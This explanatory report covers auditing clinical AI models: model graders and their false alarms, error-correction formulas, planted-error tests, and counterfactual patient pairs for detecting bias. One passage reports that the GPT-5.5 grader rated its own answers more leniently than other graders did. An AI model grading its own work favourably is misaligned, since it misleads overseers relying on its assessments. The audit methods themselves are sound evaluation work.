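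The rates don't apply to clinical notes, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. But their results show that models from different companies can share a weakness. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while the other three versions caused few errors.

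### The cost and the best use

Wienholt and colleagues needed 15 answers and 210 comparisons for each question. This cost about $0.72 per question, including $0.61 for the comparisons. Comparing every pair in both directions takes *k*(*k* − 1) comparisons for *k* answers, so the cost rises roughly with the square of the number of answers. Farquhar and colleagues compare each new answer with only one member of each existing group. If all 15 answers agree, this takes 28 comparisons.

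Using fewer answers also saves money. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a statistical method that matches the usual performance with 41% fewer answers on average. In tests by Manakul and colleagues, the correlation with human ratings of whole biographies fell only from 0.78 to 0.76 when they used four answers instead of 20. If the answers are doses or dates, an ordinary program can compare them at almost no cost.

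Checking long documents this way takes many queries. A note of 29 sentences, the average in the study by Asgari and colleagues, would need 120 queries, four to generate extra notes and 116 to compare sentences. At 200,000 notes a year, that is 24 million queries. Checking each sentence against the transcript would take 29 queries per note and should work better. When Manakul and colleagues replaced the 20 samples with the opening paragraph of the person's Wikipedia article, average precision on the harder task rose from 53% to 65%.

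Repeated sampling is therefore most useful when there is no source to check against. The hospital could use it for treatment advice, and the forensic service for general questions, such as how long a sedative remains detectable in blood. The repeats also show how often a decision changes on identical input, and this rate is the instability floor for tests that change a patient's details. A product could also run the check in live use and decline to answer when the samples disagree.

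In an audit, the method can help decide which answers an expert should read first. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong and the filter works as well as it did for GPT-4o on the radiology questions. It would flag 38 wrong answers and 286 correct ones, so about one flagged answer in eight would be wrong, compared with one in 20 overall. The 676 unflagged answers would still include 12 errors, a rate of 1.8%. That is far above a target of 0.1%, and the remaining errors would tend to be ones the model makes consistently, so the expert still has to sample the unflagged answers.

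## Grading the answers and testing the audit itself

Every audit method needs a *grader*, the person or model that decides whether an output contains an error. Clinicians, language models and panels of models all make mistakes in this role. When errors are rare, the grader's false alarms can easily outnumber the real errors.

### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose the hospital has 10,000 draft notes, 50 of which contain a severe error. A model grader catches 90% of the errors but also wrongly flags 5% of the good notes. It flags 45 bad notes and about 498 good ones, so only 45 of roughly 540 flags, or 8%, are real. This share is the grader's *positive predictive value* (PPV):

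PPV = *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*))

where *p* is the base rate, *s* is the *sensitivity* (the share of errors the grader flags) and *c* is the *specificity* (the share of good notes it passes). The table gives the PPV of a grader that catches 90% of errors.

| Notes with an error | 5% false alarms | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 67% | 91% | 99% |
| 1% | 15% | 48% | 90% |
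| 0.5% | 8% | 31% | 82% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 8% | 47% |

Catching every error would raise the PPV in the example only from 8% to 9%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 1% would raise it to 31%. In the forensic service, the same arithmetic applies to any legal question whose answer is rarely yes.

A clean result from a weak grader can also mislead. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that carry out transactions, points out that a reported error rate of 0% sets no limit on the true rate unless people have independently checked some outputs. If the hospital knows that its grader catches only 20% of errors, and the grader flags none of 3,000 notes, the upper limit on the true error rate is 0.5%, not the 0.1% that the rule of three gives for a perfect grader.

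### Correcting the observed error rate

The grader in the example flags 5.4% of notes, almost 11 times the true error rate. If the hospital knows *s* and *c*, it can work back from the flagged share *f* to the true rate:

*p* = (*f* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model graders and adds a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in *s* and *c*. In the example, the estimator gives (0.05425 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.5%.

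The numerator is a small difference between two larger numbers, so a slight mistake in *c* can make the estimate badly wrong. If the hospital put the false-alarm rate at 4% instead of 5%, it would calculate an error rate of 1.7%. At 6%, the result would be negative.

Suppose doctors grade 1,000 randomly chosen notes to measure the grader's sensitivity and specificity. According to the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use, the corrected error rate would have a standard error of about 0.86 percentage points, which is larger than the error rate. If the doctors counted the errors in those notes and ignored the grader, the standard error would be 0.22 points. The correction works much better for common errors or for graders with very few false alarms.

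The hospital also has to measure its grader again when it changes the model being audited. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had model graders mark two models' answers to biology questions. For one grader, *s* + *c* − 1 was 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on the other's. Applying a single correction to both models produced a confident conclusion that the weaker one was better. Fiedler's simulations favoured an alternative called prediction-powered inference, which starts from the human graders' count and uses the model grader only to adjust it. This method needs new human grades for each model.

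### Clinicians, single models and panels

Studies often report the rate at which a grader agrees with clinicians, but this can be a poor guide when errors are rare. The grader in the example is right about 95% of notes, while one that never flagged anything would be right about 99.5%. *Cohen's kappa* adjusts for chance agreement. It equals (*a* − *e*)/(1 − *e*), where *a* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The grader that never flags anything scores 0, but the useful one scores only 0.14 because of its false alarms. A deployer therefore needs to know a grader's sensitivity and specificity for severe errors as well as its kappa.

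*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li et al., 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used model graders. Median agreement with experts was 83% across the 13 studies compared, and median kappa was 0.78 across 10 studies. These figures depend on the choice of experts. In one study, a grader agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

Clinicians also disagree with each other. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in health conversations and tested whether models allowed for the missing information. Two independent clinicians graded 50 answers. One approved 52% and the other 70%, and their kappa was 0.47. Four model graders approved 66% to 84%. The most lenient, GPT-5.5, approved 17 of the 24 answers that the stricter clinician rejected.

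GPT-5.5 rated 14% of its own answers overconfident, while the other three graders rated 30% of them overconfident on average. Some of this gap arose because GPT-5.5 was lenient with other models' answers too. After adjusting for that, Afrasyab estimated that about 10 percentage points remained, though this was not statistically significant for GPT-5.5 alone. A hospital should still avoid having a model grade notes that the same model wrote.

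Adding models to a panel helps less than one might expect, because models tend to make the same mistakes. The design effect applies here too, so *n* graders whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are worth about *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent votes. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data for online shops, 21 graders had a correlation of 0.36, so they were worth 2.6 votes. At that correlation, no panel, however large, could be worth more than 2.8 votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found almost no benefit from adding graders beyond the fifth.

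The evidence on using panels of models as graders in clinical settings is mixed. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which concerned users with signs of psychosis, the majority vote of three models had a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, compared with 0.75 for the best single model. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) found that a panel of models agreed with expert panels more closely than a second human panel did, although the second human panel scored only 30 cases.

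A majority vote can also hide rare problems. Two clinicians and a panel of three models graded 95 simulated emergency consultations for *SycoEval-EM* (2026). The panel's kappa with each clinician was about 0.95 on the main question, whether the model gave in to the patient. But one clinician labelled 5 of the conversations as "avoidance" and the other labelled 10, while the panel labelled none.

The hospital could instead flag any note that at least one grader rejects. In Afrasyab's data, this rule caught 16 of the 24 answers that the stricter clinician rejected, while GPT-5.5 alone caught 7. The rule also wrongly flagged 3 of the 26 answers that the clinician approved. Adding graders can increase false alarms too. If five graders each flagged 5% of good notes independently, the panel would flag 23% of them.

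Omissions are especially hard for model graders to catch. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), the best set-ups caught 24.6% of omissions planted in clinical notes with a 2.7% false alarm rate, or 36.9% with a 6.2% rate. At the higher rates, screening 10,000 notes, 50 of them with an omission, would flag about 635 notes, of which about 18 would have a real omission. Physicians who reviewed notes without the source document caught only about a quarter to a third of planted omissions, so the hospital's doctors need the transcript. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) also found that model graders caught most false findings planted in radiology reports but undercounted missing ones.

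### When the result depends on the grader

The choice of grader can reverse a finding about bias. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (November 2025), Liu, Qiu and colleagues had three small models answer mental health questions from simulated patients, varying the patient's gender, race and writing style. Three small models then graded whether each answer recommended home care, a visit, or a test or referral. The average kappa between graders was only 0.118.

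Only some pairs of answering and grading models produced statistically significant differences between groups. On the same answers, one grader found that patients who wrote with little detail were advised to seek care in person more often than those who wrote with more detail. Another grader found the opposite, and both results were significant. For these treatment recommendations, the differences by gender and race were not significant. No clinician graded the answers, so the study doesn't show which grader was right. The models are also old and small, so stronger ones may agree more often. Even so, a hospital that finds a bias with one model grader should have clinicians grade a sample of the same answers before acting on it.

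*No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026), a panel method from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, shows how much the reported rate of harmful answers can depend on the scoring rules. Ministral-14B answered 3,000 questions from medical exams and research abstracts. Five open-weight models, including Ministral-14B itself, scored each answer from 0 to 1 on seven kinds of harm, such as false information and loss of privacy. An answer was "Critical" if its median score for any kind of harm reached 0.4. By this rule, 13.4% of answers were Critical on one set of exam questions, 9.0% on another and 2.9% on the research questions.

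The graders scored answers very differently. Gemma3-27B's scores for social harm were about twice the panel average, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's scores for false information were less than half the average. Using the median limits the influence of any one grader, but a harm then registers only if at least three of the five detect it. The graders' instructions described scores from 0.2 to 0.5 as "minor concerns", so some answers were rated Critical for problems that the graders had scored as minor.

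No physician checked the labels, so the 13.4% can't be read as the share of unsafe answers. If the panel caught 80% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 10% of safe ones, the true share would be (0.134 − 0.1)/0.7, or about 5%. The 80% and 10% are invented, and the study reports no measured values for either.

### A two-stage design

A hospital can use a model grader to save time without relying on it for the final error rate. The grader screens all 10,000 notes. Doctors then read all of the roughly 540 flagged notes and a random sample of the other 9,460, comparing each with its transcript. They should not know which notes the grader flagged, because they might read those more carefully. The estimated number of errors is

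confirmed errors among the flagged notes + *N* × *k*/*m*

where *N* is the number of unflagged notes, *m* is the number of them that the doctors read and *k* is the number of errors they find there.

Suppose the doctors confirm 45 errors among the flagged notes and find one in a sample of 1,000 unflagged notes. That one error represents about 9.5 errors among all the unflagged notes, so the estimated total is about 54 and the grader's estimated sensitivity is 83%. If the grader has missed five errors, the doctors have a 57% chance of finding none in the sample. When they find none, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 28 missed errors, so the upper limit for the whole batch is 73 errors, or 0.73%.

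The doctors would have read about 1,540 notes. A simple random sample of that size would contain about eight errors and give an upper limit of about 0.9%. The two-stage design gives a somewhat tighter limit and finds many more errors for the hospital to study and correct. But to show with 95% confidence that the grader missed no more than five errors, the doctors would have to read about 3,700 unflagged notes and find no errors in them.

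The sample is better at exposing a bad grader. If the grader caught only 37% of errors, as in the omission test, 1,000 unflagged notes would contain three or four errors on average, and the chance of finding at least one would be about 97%.

### Planting errors to test the auditor

These calculations assume that the doctors recognise every error they read. To test this, someone else can take notes known to be correct, plant one error in some of them and mix them all into the audit. The share of planted errors that the doctors find estimates their sensitivity. The same test works for a model grader, and the untouched notes show how often either raises a false alarm. At a natural error rate of 0.5%, the hospital would need about 20,000 notes to get 100 errors, but it can plant 100 directly. If the doctors find 90 of them, the 95% interval for their sensitivity is 83% to 94%.

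The planted errors need checking too. For *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), a model confirmed that each planted error was of the intended type, could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and fitted the surrounding text, and clinicians also reviewed the errors. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tested model graders on pairs of correct and faulty actions by AI agents working in patient records. The graders needed the record system's output, because the error might not be visible in the final answer. Giving them the agent's reasoning helped little, and graders specialised in medicine were not necessarily better.

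Planted errors are often easier to find than natural ones. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, one grader scored 0.939 on planted false statements but 0.827 on errors that physicians had selected. When the researchers moved from planted omissions to real notes, both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate rose steeply. A grader's results on planted errors may therefore not hold for a hospital's own notes.

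An auditor can also find nearly every planted flaw and still raise too many false alarms. GPT-6 Astra did this when it queried Liu and Yang's stroke prediction models, which are not language models. The test included 24 models with a planted flaw and eight unaltered ones, and GPT-6 Astra was not told which were which. Each flaw was a risk estimate too low for one group, a risk factor with its effect reversed, or an abrupt jump in risk with no medical reason.

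All three runs on each flawed model gave the same result, so the 96% success rate rests on only 24 independent tests and has a 95% interval of 80% to 99%. The one flaw GPT-6 Astra missed was the smallest of the reversed effects. A program that Liu and Yang wrote to look for the three kinds of flaw being tested found all 24. GPT-6 Astra's prompt named the three kinds of problem to report, so the study doesn't show how well it would find an unexpected kind.

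GPT-6 Astra also reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on unaltered models. Most of the reports that failed the program's check described something that was in the model but too small to pass, while 15% of all checkable reports described something the program could not find. The number of reported problems was therefore a poor sign of whether a model had a planted flaw. The order was more useful, since GPT-6 Astra listed the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 runs that found it. A program could check these reports easily because the audited models return numbers. If a model reports possible errors in clinical notes, a doctor has to check many of them.

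### Are the test cases realistic?

An audit can mislead even with an accurate grader if its test cases don't resemble real use. Chang and colleagues called a test clinically plausible if a practising clinician might ask the same thing in routine work, even if the information was incomplete or wrong. They found 11 studies with plausible tests, 3 with a mixture of plausible and implausible tests, and 19 with no plausible ones. Even among the 19 studies that involved experts, only eight had plausible tests.

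Of the 19 implausible studies, 15 used deceptive prompts, such as a request to explain why a wrong answer was right. Three others used inputs that would not occur in practice, such as records with medical terms replaced by a placeholder. The hospital can test for similar weaknesses with realistic inputs, such as a drug name a patient misremembers or a result the record lists as not available. The review left out studies that tested only summaries, so its figures don't cover tools for drafting notes.

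Automatic changes to real cases can also go wrong. When Afrasyab checked 33 of the shortened conversations, 24 broke off mid-word, 14 could still be answered without the missing text, and 7 did not involve a clinical decision. The model may infer from a half-finished word that something is missing, but it would get no such clue from a patient who forgets to mention a symptom. A clinician should read a sample of altered cases before the hospital runs thousands of them.

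The remaining implausible study changed a basic attribute of the patient, such as gender, for no clinical reason. No two real patients are identical except for gender, but an artificial pair like this can show whether gender alone changes the model's answer.

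## Changing patient details that should not matter

A *counterfactual pair* is two versions of an artificial patient's case that differ in one detail that should not change the answer, such as the patient's gender, race, name, housing, insurance or way of writing. The *flip rate* is the share of pairs in which the model's decision changes. The tester doesn't need to know the right decision, only that it should be the same for both versions, so it is easy to test hundreds of cases. Because the test doesn't check whether the decisions are right, a model that undertreats everyone equally will pass.

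### Making the pairs

Suppose the hospital wants to know whether a patient's insurance affects the painkillers a model suggests. It takes 300 case descriptions and removes anything that reveals the insurance. It then makes two versions of each case that differ only in one added line, "Insurance: private" or "Insurance: Medicaid" (the US public programme for people on low incomes). The hospital defines the decision to compare in advance, such as whether the model recommends an opioid, so that a program can compare the answers. It runs the two versions in separate conversations and in random order, so that a model update halfway through can't affect only one version. It then counts the pairs in which the decision changed and records the direction of each change.

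Both versions need an insurance line. If only the Medicaid version had one, the test would mix the effect of the insurance with the effect of an extra line. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) corrected a similar mistake in an early design, which mentioned English proficiency only for patients whose English was limited. The paper also recommends control versions that change an irrelevant detail, such as eye colour, or add an invented nationality. If eye colour changes decisions as often as race does, the model may be reacting to any change in wording.

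The added detail also has to fit the case. *Beyond Accuracy* (Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) put phrases such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" in front of 150 medical exam questions. Of 5,400 answers from six models, 20.3% differed from the answer to the original question. But the program that added the phrases used the age of 45 whenever a question didn't open with a patient's age, so a question about a newborn could begin with a 45-year-old. It also added a patient to a statistics question about cancer risk that didn't need one. Some models may have changed their answers because the question no longer made sense.

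### When the detail matters medically

Some details that look irrelevant affect the right treatment, so the tester has to exclude pairs of cases where changing the detail would change that treatment. Before swapping patients' genders, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, used a program to remove every case that contained a word from a long list, including "pregnant", "prostate" and "testosterone". This is quick but crude. The list also includes "period", so the program could discard a patient who had a brief period of dizziness. It could also keep a young woman with lower abdominal pain if the text never mentioned pregnancy, although a doctor would order a pregnancy test for her and not for a man. A clinician should therefore review the pairs that remain.

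Sometimes a patient detail justifies changing a decision in only one direction. A doctor may have good reason to schedule an earlier follow-up for a patient with limited English, but not a later one. Bellibatlu and colleagues list such exceptions before the test and do not count differences in the justified direction as evidence of bias. They allow no exception for insurance in decisions about pain relief or urgency, because the audit should find those differences. They chose the exceptions themselves, without clinicians. A hospital should have its own clinicians write the list before anyone sees the results.

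### How often the answer changes anyway

Some decisions change even when the tester reruns an identical case. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured this baseline instability in August and September 2026 with an AI agent that worked through 16 invented cases in stages, from triage to prescribing and documentation. They ran each case ten times with the same wording, then compared every run with every other.

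The main model, which the software reported as Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its decision in 8.7% of comparisons. In an earlier pilot, the agent recommended intensive care for a patient with signs of heart damage on one run but not on the next.

| Decision | Floor for the main model | Range across six models |
|---|---:|---:|
| Move to intensive care | 2.2% | 0% to 6% |
| Prescribe any opioid | 2.5% | 1% to 11% |
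| Refer to another service | 7.5% | 0% to 44% |
| Treat as urgent | 7.6% | 0% to 44% |
| Admit to hospital | 14.2% | 3% to 31% |
| Advise caution with controlled substances | 17.9% | 10% to 20% |

The floors for individual decisions are imprecise because there were only 16 cases. The 95% interval for caution with controlled substances runs from 6% to 30%. That was also the only decision for which the agent had no criteria, so the model may have interpreted the question differently each time. A clearer question might have lowered the floor.

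The main model gave the same answer all ten times for 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision, so all the disagreement came from the other 21. A hospital that tests only clear-cut cases would therefore measure a floor that is too low for borderline patients.

Across all six decisions, the six models' floors ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. The two smallest models of known size had the lowest and highest floors, so a deployer can't guess a model's floor from its size. At a temperature of zero, three of the four models on the researchers' own computer had no floor, but another model, rented from a provider, still changed 2.3% of its decisions. Taking the majority vote of five runs reduced the main model's floor by only 39%. Because the floor depends on the settings, a hospital should measure it with the settings it will use for patients.

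### Why a flip rate near the floor proves little

Suppose the model recommends an opioid with probability *p* for one version of a case and *q* for the other. The decision flips if the model recommends it for only one of them, which has a probability of

*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) = *p* + *q* − 2*pq*

By the same reasoning, the floors of the two versions are 2*p*(1 − *p*) and 2*q*(1 − *q*), and their average is *p* + *q* − *p*² − *q*². Subtracting this average from the flip rate leaves *p*² − 2*pq* + *q*², which is (*q* − *p*)². If δ is the difference *q* − *p*, then

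expected flip rate = average floor + δ²

If the detail has no effect, the expected flip rate equals the floor. An effect raises it by only the square of the difference in probability, which is tiny unless the difference is large. Suppose the probability of an opioid is 0.30 for one group of patients and 0.40 for another. The two floors are 0.42 and 0.48, which average 0.45, and the expected flip rate is 0.46. The second group receives opioids a third more often than the first, yet the flip rate is only one percentage point above the average floor. In an audit of 300 pairs, chance would often move the flip rate by three points.

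The flip rate can be lower than the floor if the tester measures the floor on only one version. If the hospital reran only the version with a probability of 0.40, it would compare a flip rate of 0.46 with a floor of 0.48 and might wrongly conclude that the model was fair.

### Counting the direction of each change

The direction of the changes gives much stronger evidence. In 1,000 pairs like those in the example, the model would recommend an opioid for only the second version in about 280 pairs, and for only the first in about 180. If the detail had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way. *McNemar's test* gives the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven, which here is less than 1 in 100,000.

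This test needs only one run of each version and no estimate of the floor. With about 360 pairs, the hospital would have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 0.30 to 0.40. Comparing the flip rate with the floor would take about 19,000 pairs for the same chance, even if the hospital knew the floor exactly.

A test of direction can still miss effects that cancel out across cases. Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated audits of 300 cases in which the changed detail raised the probability of a decision by 0.10 in every case, and McNemar's test detected this in 94% of the audits. When the detail raised the probability in half the cases and lowered it in the other half, the test detected a difference in only about 5% of the audits, no better than its false alarm rate. The flip rates in the two simulations were almost the same.

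A model that gave women too little pain relief for fractures and too much for migraine could therefore pass. To catch this, the hospital can choose groups of cases in advance and test each group separately. It can also run both versions of a case many times and estimate δ for that case alone.

Neither method can distinguish bias from noise in a very small audit. In the researchers' four-case pilot, describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid changed 6 of 24 decisions, while rerunning the original description changed 5. The comparison was also flawed because the researchers had reworded one prescribing request, which the model had refused, for the original patient but not for the others.

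### An audit of pain treatment

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, November 2026) tested 17 models in 24 configurations, some with reasoning on and others with it off. The models included GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and many open-weight models. Each case appeared with eight patients, a man and a woman from each of four racial groups. Some prompts stated the patient's race and sex, while others used a name instead. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give an opioid.

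In a pilot, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models copied it every time. A copied rating can't reveal bias, so Young and Matthews removed the ratings and described the patient's behavior instead. A hospital could make the same mistake by using test cases that already give the answer.

None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man showed a significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. Every difference in pain ratings was equivalent to zero within one point. On 50 cases written by a clinician, 237 of 238 differences were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point. Six differences were significant under a narrower correction that covered only the seven comparisons in each test, and all six favoured Black patients. The largest differences were 0.17 points in pain ratings and 10 percentage points in how often a model offered an opioid.

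The models differed from each other far more. When the patient was a White man, the share of answers recommending the high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across models. Even two copies of the same model, Gemma 3 12B, differed by about 25 percentage points. One ran on a local computer and the other through an API, with different numerical precision and software. A hospital that changes its provider should therefore repeat the audit even if the model's name stays the same.

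These results are reassuring about pain ratings but less so about opioids. The first part of the study used six cases that a language model drafted and no clinician reviewed, and it could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often patients were recommended a strong opioid. With the clinician's 50 cases, the study could still rule out only differences larger than about 16 points in opioid offers. The clinician chose to offer a low dose in all 50, so these cases can't show whether a model is more likely to refuse some patients an opioid when refusing is right. Young and Matthews also used only one prompt format, with short structured answers, and the commercial models were small or older. A model that writes a long note from a full record might behave differently.

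Their study also shows how to reduce noise. Where the provider allowed it, they gave both versions of a case the same *random seed*, the number that determines the model's random choices. For Gemma 3 12B, changing the stated race or sex then changed the decision on strong opioids in only 5.7% of pairs. Comparing this with the floor of 17.9% would be misleading, because the floor came from pairs with different seeds. It would make the model look more consistent between patients than across repeated runs of the same case. When Young and Matthews used different seeds for the two patients, the flip rate was 19.3%, close to the floor.

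### Names, labels and dialect

The result of an audit can depend on how the tester signals a patient's race or sex. In the name tests, Gemma 3 12B rated the pain of all seven other groups slightly higher than White men's. Most of the gap came from one of the two White men's names, Greg Baker. The other groups' ratings were on average 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker's, but only 0.01 points higher than those of the other White man, Todd Walsh. Young and Matthews did not test this difference formally, but if they had used only Greg Baker, they might have reported that the model favours everyone except White men.

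*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of demographic cue in 14.8 million requests for advice about health, salaries and the law. The prompts stated the user's race and sex, gave a first name, included an earlier conversation or, for race only, used African American English. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two cues led to clearly opposite conclusions about which racial group received more favourable advice. A tester who used only one cue would disagree with the majority of cues about the direction of the gap 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender. These figures measure disagreement rather than error, because the majority may be wrong.

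One reason is that models don't always recognise the cue. When asked to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified 99% of Black users from an explicit label but only 9% to 36% from a name, depending on the list of names, and fewer than 2% from an earlier conversation. An audit that finds no difference between names may therefore show only that the model did not associate them with race.

Cues also carry other information, since a name can suggest age or social class and dialect changes the grammar of the question. One small model, OLMo2-7B, never guessed that users writing in African American English were Black, yet its answers differed more between that dialect and standard English than the other two models' answers did. The wording of the question alone was enough to change its advice. The harm to patients is the same whether or not the model has inferred their race.

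*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compared six kinds of cue and also found that the gap between groups depended on which kind was used. Explicit labels, which can look unnatural, produced more bias than subtler cues. A hospital should use the cues that appear in its own records, such as names, addresses and the presence of an interpreter, with several examples of each. It should report each cue's results separately, because opposite effects could cancel out in an average.

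### Tone and spelling

Patients describe the same symptoms in different ways, and a model's advice can change with the tone. Gourabathina and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite 295 patients' descriptions, once to sound more dramatic and once to sound less certain. The changes were small. In one dramatic version, a patient's arms "really sometimes hurt" after a sneeze instead of "sometimes hurt". Five models, all now old, then decided whether each patient could stay at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral.

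GPT-4o agreed with the majority of physicians on 91.7% of the original descriptions. Its accuracy fell by 10 percentage points when the tone was dramatic, and Qwen2.5-32B's fell by 16. The models already recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and the rewritten descriptions often made this worse.

A dramatic description might reasonably worry a doctor too. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore showed the rewritten cases to physicians, none of whom saw two versions of the same case, and repeated the analysis using only the cases where the majority's advice stayed the same. Averaged over changes in tone and gender, GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points of accuracy and Qwen2.5-32B lost 13.0. The physicians' accuracy hardly changed, partly because the analysis left out the cases where their advice changed. Random variation probably doesn't explain the models' losses, since it should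 raise accuracy about as often as it lowers it.

Rewriting can also change the medical content by accident. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compares how clinicians and models respond to changes in gender, style and format. It found that summaries written by a model shifted the clinicians' treatment decisions but not the models'. A summary can leave out or play down a symptom, so the clinicians may be right to change their answer, and a model that gives the same answer for both versions may be making an error.

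Spelling needs a separate test, because the tone rewrites did not introduce mistakes. The hospital could collect misspellings from real patient messages and insert them into correctly spelled ones at their natural rate. It should leave drug names, doses and words such as "not" alone. Misspelled drug names need their own set of cases, because they can make it unclear which drug the patient means. If a patient writes something between hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure, and hydroxyzine, which treats itching and anxiety, the model should ask which one they mean. For the other misspellings, McNemar's test can show whether the model recommends less care for people who spell badly, who may include patients with dyslexia or little schooling.

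### Adding facts that should not matter

A tester can also add irrelevant details instead of changing existing ones. *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry* (Panda, Bose and Joshi, April 2026) used this method with 50 invented psychiatric patients. Each profile began with 15 relevant facts, such as the diagnosis and a depression score. The researchers then added up to 50 irrelevant ones, five at a time, including the patient's eye colour and favourite season. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o mini scored each patient's risk of needing hospital treatment. Each model scored every version of a profile five times with each of four prompt styles, for a total of 44,000 scores.

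Panda and colleagues measured how far each patient's average score moved from the original in either direction. The largest jump came with the first five irrelevant facts, and they conclude that even a little irrelevant information can make a model unreliable. But random variation alone would produce the same pattern, because the original profile has a change of zero by definition, while any new set of runs will give a slightly different average. If single scores had a standard deviation of 4 points, two sets of five runs on an unchanged profile would differ by about 2 points on average. The researchers did not report how large this difference was for their data.

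If the changes grow as more facts are added, that is better evidence that irrelevant facts affect the scores, because constant random variation would not cause growth. The abstract reports a significant increase for all models and prompts, but in the detailed results the increase was significant in only 10 of the 16 combinations of model and prompt, and in 8 after correction for multiple comparisons. It was significant for GPT-4o mini with every prompt, but for Gemini with only one, and not after correction. The evidence is therefore fairly strong for some models and weak for others.

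The models' answers also included a stated weight for each fact. In some, being bilingual lowered the risk score by 0.5, while having a driving licence raised it by 0.5 as a "potential barrier to accessing care". These explanations are strange enough to investigate further, but the study did not check whether they reflect how the models produced their scores.

Some of the added facts may be relevant. A psychiatrist might reasonably consider relationship status and exercise, for example, when judging whether a patient can cope at home. A hospital that repeats the test should first have psychiatrists approve the list of facts. It should also run each unchanged profile in two separate sets, to measure how much the score varies when nothing has been added, and record whether each added fact raises or lowers the score.

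## Patients whose description changes the answer

Researchers have changed patients' details in hundreds of thousands of prompts, mostly about emergency care and psychiatry. Their results often conflict. Few of the studies measured how often a model's answer changes when it gets the same case again, and allowing for that variation makes some of the most striking numbers less alarming.

### Nine models and 1,000 emergency cases

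Mahmud Omar's group, which also ran the planted-detail tests, published the largest study in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. The researchers gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, half of them real, and presented each case with 32 different patient backgrounds. The models made more than 1.7 million recommendations about urgency, tests, treatment and mental health assessment. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, the models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients and advised no further tests more often for low-income patients.

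Other groups received more care than their cases called for. The review *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment for Black, homeless and LGBTQIA+ patients. They recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups about six to seven times as often as for other groups. The patterns appeared in all nine models and held after correction for multiple tests. An unnecessary procedure carries risks, and an unwarranted psychiatric referral may distract from the patient's real problem.

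Neither account gives the underlying rates, so a ratio of six or seven could mean a rise from 1% to 7% or from 10% to 70%. Neither gives an instability floor either. The 1.7 million outputs amount to about six for each combination of model, case and background, but they cover several questions, so few may be repeats. Still, random variation should push recommendations in both directions, so it is unlikely to explain such a large and consistent gap.

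### Women in emergency triage

In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested whether models rate women's emergencies as less urgent than men's. They took 9,346 cases from a Boston hospital's records and gave each patient an invented first name. They then made a second version of each case with the opposite gender and a new name typical of the same racial group. Five models, none of them among today's leading models, rated each patient on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (needs immediate life-saving treatment) to 5 (least urgent).

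The five models changed their ratings in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs. Young and Matthews had decided in advance to treat anything above 5% as more than random variation, so all five failed. But they measured random variation only for Gemini-3-Flash, which changed 2 of 499 ratings when they ran the same cases twice.

Another part of the study suggests that some of the other models had much higher rates of random flips. To test a possible remedy, Young and Matthews removed the name, age and gender from both versions and replaced "he" and "she" with "they". This should have made the two versions identical, so any remaining flips were probably random.

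| Model | Flip rate after gender swap | Flip rate with name, age and gender removed | Net share of pairs with the woman rated less urgent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 4.4% |
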